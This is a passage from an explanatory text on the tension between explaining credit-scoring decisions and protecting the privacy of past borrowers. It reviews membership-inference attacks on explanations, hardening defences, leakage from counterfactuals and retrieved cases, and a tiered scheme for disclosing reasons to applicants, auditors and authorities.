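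The conflict at this level is largely avoidable because few of these readers need a full explanation of an individual decision. A complaints handler needs a one-sentence reason, and most vendors need no explanation.

### Borrowers in the training data

An explanation given to a new applicant can reveal something about past borrowers, who gain nothing from it. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was used to train the model. If the model belongs to a lender, a successful attack shows that the person once borrowed there. An attack on a medical model can reveal much more, because if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone in the training data has that disease.

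*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) showed that attributions computed from gradients can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to make a model confident on the records it learns from. Small changes to the input hardly affect a confident prediction, so its attributions are small and vary little.

For example, in a logistic model, the gradient of the estimated risk is risk × (1 − risk) × weights. With the weights (2, −1), this is (0.50, −0.25) for an applicant at 50% risk and about (0.04, −0.02) for one at 2%. The attacker treats anyone whose attributions vary less than a chosen threshold as a past borrower. This is unreliable for clear-cut applicants, who would get attributions that vary little whether or not they were in the training data.

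To infer whether a record was in the training data, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, train many imitation models, some with the record and some without it, and check which group's explanations look more like the real one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, one version of the attack found 12% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The threshold attack found 1.1% at the same false-alarm rate. The AUC rose only from 0.56 to 0.61, so an auditor who looked only at that average would have missed most of the improvement. Huang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning with differential privacy greatly weakened their attacks while accuracy stayed high.

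An attacker who flags 12% of members and 1% of non-members can be wrong about most of the people flagged. Suppose the attacker has records on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 borrowed from the lender. The attack flags 120 borrowers and 990 other people, so a flagged person has an 11% chance of having been a borrower. If half of the 100,000 people had borrowed, that chance would be 92%.

### Hardening an explanation

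Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) built a stronger attack in *DeepLeak*, then changed the explanations to resist it. They tested 15 explanation methods on three image collections. The table shows the percentage of training pictures the attack found at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, for four of the methods and two of the collections. Anchors, the only method in the table not described earlier, looks for a set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same.

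| Method | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, hardened | Traffic signs, default | Traffic signs, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.04 | 0.00 | 28.83 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 10.26 | 0.12 | 21.52 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.88 | 0.34 | 43.52 | 15.88 |
| Anchors | 45.44 | 14.16 | 80.80 | 0.00 |

The default figures are close to a worst case. The attacker had some of the real training pictures, and the researchers kept the best of 20 runs. They also prepared the attack with non-members from a different distribution, which can make members and non-members easier to tell apart. When both came from the same distribution, the attack found only 0.41% of CIFAR-10 members with SHAP and 0.37% with LIME. An attacker with none of the real training pictures found 5.2% with SHAP and 4.6% with LIME.

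Hardening a method with adjustable settings means searching for settings that leak less. With SHAP, dividing a picture into fewer patches improved privacy. The nearest equivalent for a loan application would be to assign shares to phrases instead of single words.

For methods without such settings, extreme shares in the output are capped, weak ones are set to zero, and noise is added. These changes can hide the main reason for a refusal, which the applicant needs to know. If the lender caps every share at 0.10, the earlier Shapley values of 0.19 and 0.12 both become 0.10, and which phrase looks like the main reason then depends on the noise.

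Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their defences reduce utility by an average of no more than 3.3%, but by utility they mean stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A stable explanation may not be faithful to the model, since one that gave every feature a share of zero would be perfectly stable. They considered a measure of fidelity but dropped it because its values were inconsistent across methods. A lender that used these defences would therefore have to repeat its faithfulness tests. The defences also have no formal guarantee, and the researchers tuned them against their own attack, so a different attack might do better.

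Both of these recent studies used only pictures, and Duddu and Boutet used tables. None of the three attacked the explanations of a decision model that scores text embeddings. Such a model can also be overconfident about its training records, so the same mechanism may apply to it, but the studies' percentages can't be carried over. A full list of shares for 768 coordinates would be the closest match to what the researchers attacked. The applicant loses nothing if the lender keeps that list internal, since she can't use it. A notice that names one fact gives an attacker far less information, though none of these studies tested one.

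### Counterfactuals and other people's records

Some methods build the hypothetical applicant in a counterfactual explanation from real applicants, so the explanation may reveal information about them. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, tested whether an outsider could exploit this without access to the model. The attacker collects counterfactuals that many customers have received and treats them as a synthetic copy of the training data. If they cluster unusually closely around someone's record, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Limiting queries per customer doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't query the model.

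The attack mostly did little better than chance. Across four ways of generating counterfactuals, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.53 on a home-equity credit dataset and 0.51 on two larger income datasets. It reached 0.60 to 0.69 only on Compas, a recidivism dataset with 6,172 people. The Compas result is still a warning for a small lender, whose model may memorise more of its few borrowers.

One of the four methods returns the closest training record with the desired outcome. Another, NICE, starts from the applicant's values and copies in values from such a record until the decision changes. On Compas, which has eight features, each NICE counterfactual exactly matched three training records on average. On the credit dataset, which has 23 features, it matched almost none. An exact match on eight broad features may not identify anyone, and a counterfactual may still leak information without matching a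 record. Babaei and colleagues conclude that more realistic counterfactuals leak more, but their highest AUC came from a method whose counterfactuals never exactly matched a training record.

A lender can avoid quoting other borrowers in an explanation by editing the applicant's own sentence. "Without the six months off work, we would have approved the loan" contains no one else's data, although many such explanations together still reveal something about the model's decision boundary. "We approved a customer who wrote that she had just returned from maternity leave" would disclose a past borrower's text.

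### Showing similar cases

Explanation and privacy conflict most when the explanation consists of other people's records. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, discusses influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training records that affected it most. Everyone on such a list was in the training data, so an attacker who sees it doesn't have to infer their membership.

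Retrieval raises the same problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, which predicts how emergency patients will fare. PRISM uses heart recordings and structured records, not text embeddings. For each patient, it finds the three most similar past visits in each of two indexes, averages their embeddings, and passes only the averages to a language model, so the model never receives an individual past patient's record, diagnosis or outcome.

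Shafiq and colleagues warn that this protection would disappear if a hospital displayed the matched patients to justify a prediction. Staff would see those patients' attributes and outcomes directly. Removing names might not help, because a patient matched on a rare combination of findings may be the only one in the hospital's data with that combination. The averages also give incomplete protection, because someone who has an average and two of the three embeddings can multiply the average by three and subtract the two to get the third.

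The displayed cases might also be poor evidence. Shafiq and colleagues point out that patients with similar embeddings may differ in treatment or in unrecorded illnesses. In their tests, retrieval raised PRISM's AUC from 0.899 to 0.909, but a rule that predicted each outcome from its frequency among the 50 nearest past visits reached only 0.526, barely better than guessing.

The loan officer in the earlier example saw five similar applications, two of which had ended in default. If 15% of all borrowers default, about one in six random groups of five will contain at least two defaulters, so the officer has learned very little about this applicant and has read private details about five other people. The lender could instead tell the officer that 31 of the 200 most similar borrowers defaulted (also an invented figure). This total exposes no one's text and is much less subject to chance. The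 officer would still need to know whether the system chose those 200 because their applications mention illness. The lender can check this by comparing how often illness appears in that group's applications and in those of all borrowers.

### Protecting the formula instead of the people

A lender may also have a commercial interest in keeping its model secret from competitors, and protecting that interest can work against the privacy of the people involved. In the four-question model, two applicants whose shares for illness are +0.40 and −0.10 could compare explanations and calculate that question's weight, 0.50. They would learn nothing about past borrowers, but a competitor who did this for every question would have most of the formula.

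*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a defence for models made of if-then rules. Suppose one rule refuses everybody with a work gap of five months or more. Stating it would reveal a large part of the model. The defence adds conditions to the explanation that are true of the applicant but irrelevant to the rule, such as "and is consolidating card debt". Everyone who fits the longer explanation is still refused, so Zhong and colleagues count it as faithful. They choose the extra conditions so that the explanation fits as few people in the training data as possible.

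On three credit datasets, this usually revealed less about the model than stating the rule did. None of the applicants whom the model would have approved fitted one of its explanations for a refusal, whereas 3% to 20% of them fitted one of LIME's.

The extra condition can still mislead the applicant. She might pay off her cards, reapply and be refused again because of the gap. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people consolidating card debt and one for everyone else, without changing any decision. They also propose adding a note that there may be other reasons for the refusal. Neither helps her see that the debt made no difference, and it is doubtful that the note would satisfy the EU requirement to explain the principles actually applied.

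The method also favours descriptions that fit very few people, but protecting past borrowers requires descriptions that fit many, because one that matches only one training record could single out that borrower. The method could be used with yes/no questions about a text, but not with a model that scores a dense embedding, because such a model has no rule to which a condition could be added.

### Different explanations for different readers

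According to Zhong and colleagues, people can use a faithful reason to check their data, appeal, consider legal action, improve their situation or ask for more information. These steps need different amounts of detail, so the lender can disclose more as the need grows.

Suppose the lender now removes statements about health before it embeds a text. The encoder receives "Consolidating card debt after six months off work; back full time since March", and the estimated risk is 0.56. Four natural rewrites with no hint of a gap score between 0.41 and 0.46, all below the 0.50 limit. (The figures are invented.)

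| Reader | Receives | Does not receive | Can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant, in the notice | "You mentioned six months off work. Without this, we would have approved the loan." | The tests and the scores | Whether the fact is right |
| The applicant, on request | The text that the encoder received, and the outcome for each rewrite | Exact scores, weights and other people's records | Whether the text and the rewrites are fair |
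| An auditor | Totals for thousands of decisions | Names, texts and individual explanations | Whether the lender's reasons are usually true |
| An authority or court | The full text, the embedding, both models and any retrieved cases | Records that have no bearing on the case | Whether this reason is true |

The notice lets the applicant correct the length of the gap if it was four months and not six, but she has to take the lender's word that the gap decided the outcome. She also can't see other errors. For example, the notice might look the same if the software had deleted "back full time" along with the diagnosis.

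**Evidence on request.** Seeing the text as the encoder received it would let the applicant catch that error. The lender should confirm her identity first, because an impostor would otherwise get her text. For each rewrite, it can show "approved" or "refused" instead of an exact score, because exact scores would make the model easier to copy. She still has to trust that the lender ran the tests and didn't choose rewrites to suit itself. She could check this better if the lender let her submit a few versions of her own. Limiting the number would slow down a competitor trying to copy the model, though not one who recruited many applicants. At this level, she can't find out how the lender treated other people, such as applicants who took six months of parental leave.

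An auditor can make that comparison without reading anyone's application, because the lender runs the auditor's tests inside its own systems and returns only totals. The auditor can slip in invented applications with known answers to check that the lender ran the tests.

Totals can still expose individuals. Suppose a lender reports 12 refusals among 40 applicants who mentioned illness, then corrects the figures to 11 among 39 after one applicant withdraws her data. Anyone who knows who withdrew can infer that she mentioned illness and was refused. The lender can avoid this by withholding totals for small groups and not publishing totals that differ by one person.

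The applicant can't tell from the auditor's report whether the reason in her own notice was true. If the tests confirm 98% of 5,000 notices, the other 100 people received a false reason, and the lender should have to find them and write to them again.

**Records for an authority.** An authority or a court-appointed expert can rerun the encoder and the decision model on the applicant's text and confirm both the score and the reason. This is also the only level of disclosure at which anyone outside the lender should see the past applications that a search retrieved. The authority or court decides how much of the material to pass on to the applicant.

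If the lender withholds some of the evidence, the applicant can't argue against it, and she may wait a long time for a result. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that she was entitled to more information and the EU judgment on what that meant. If a lender deletes the text or loses the old encoder during such a wait, nobody can check the reason.
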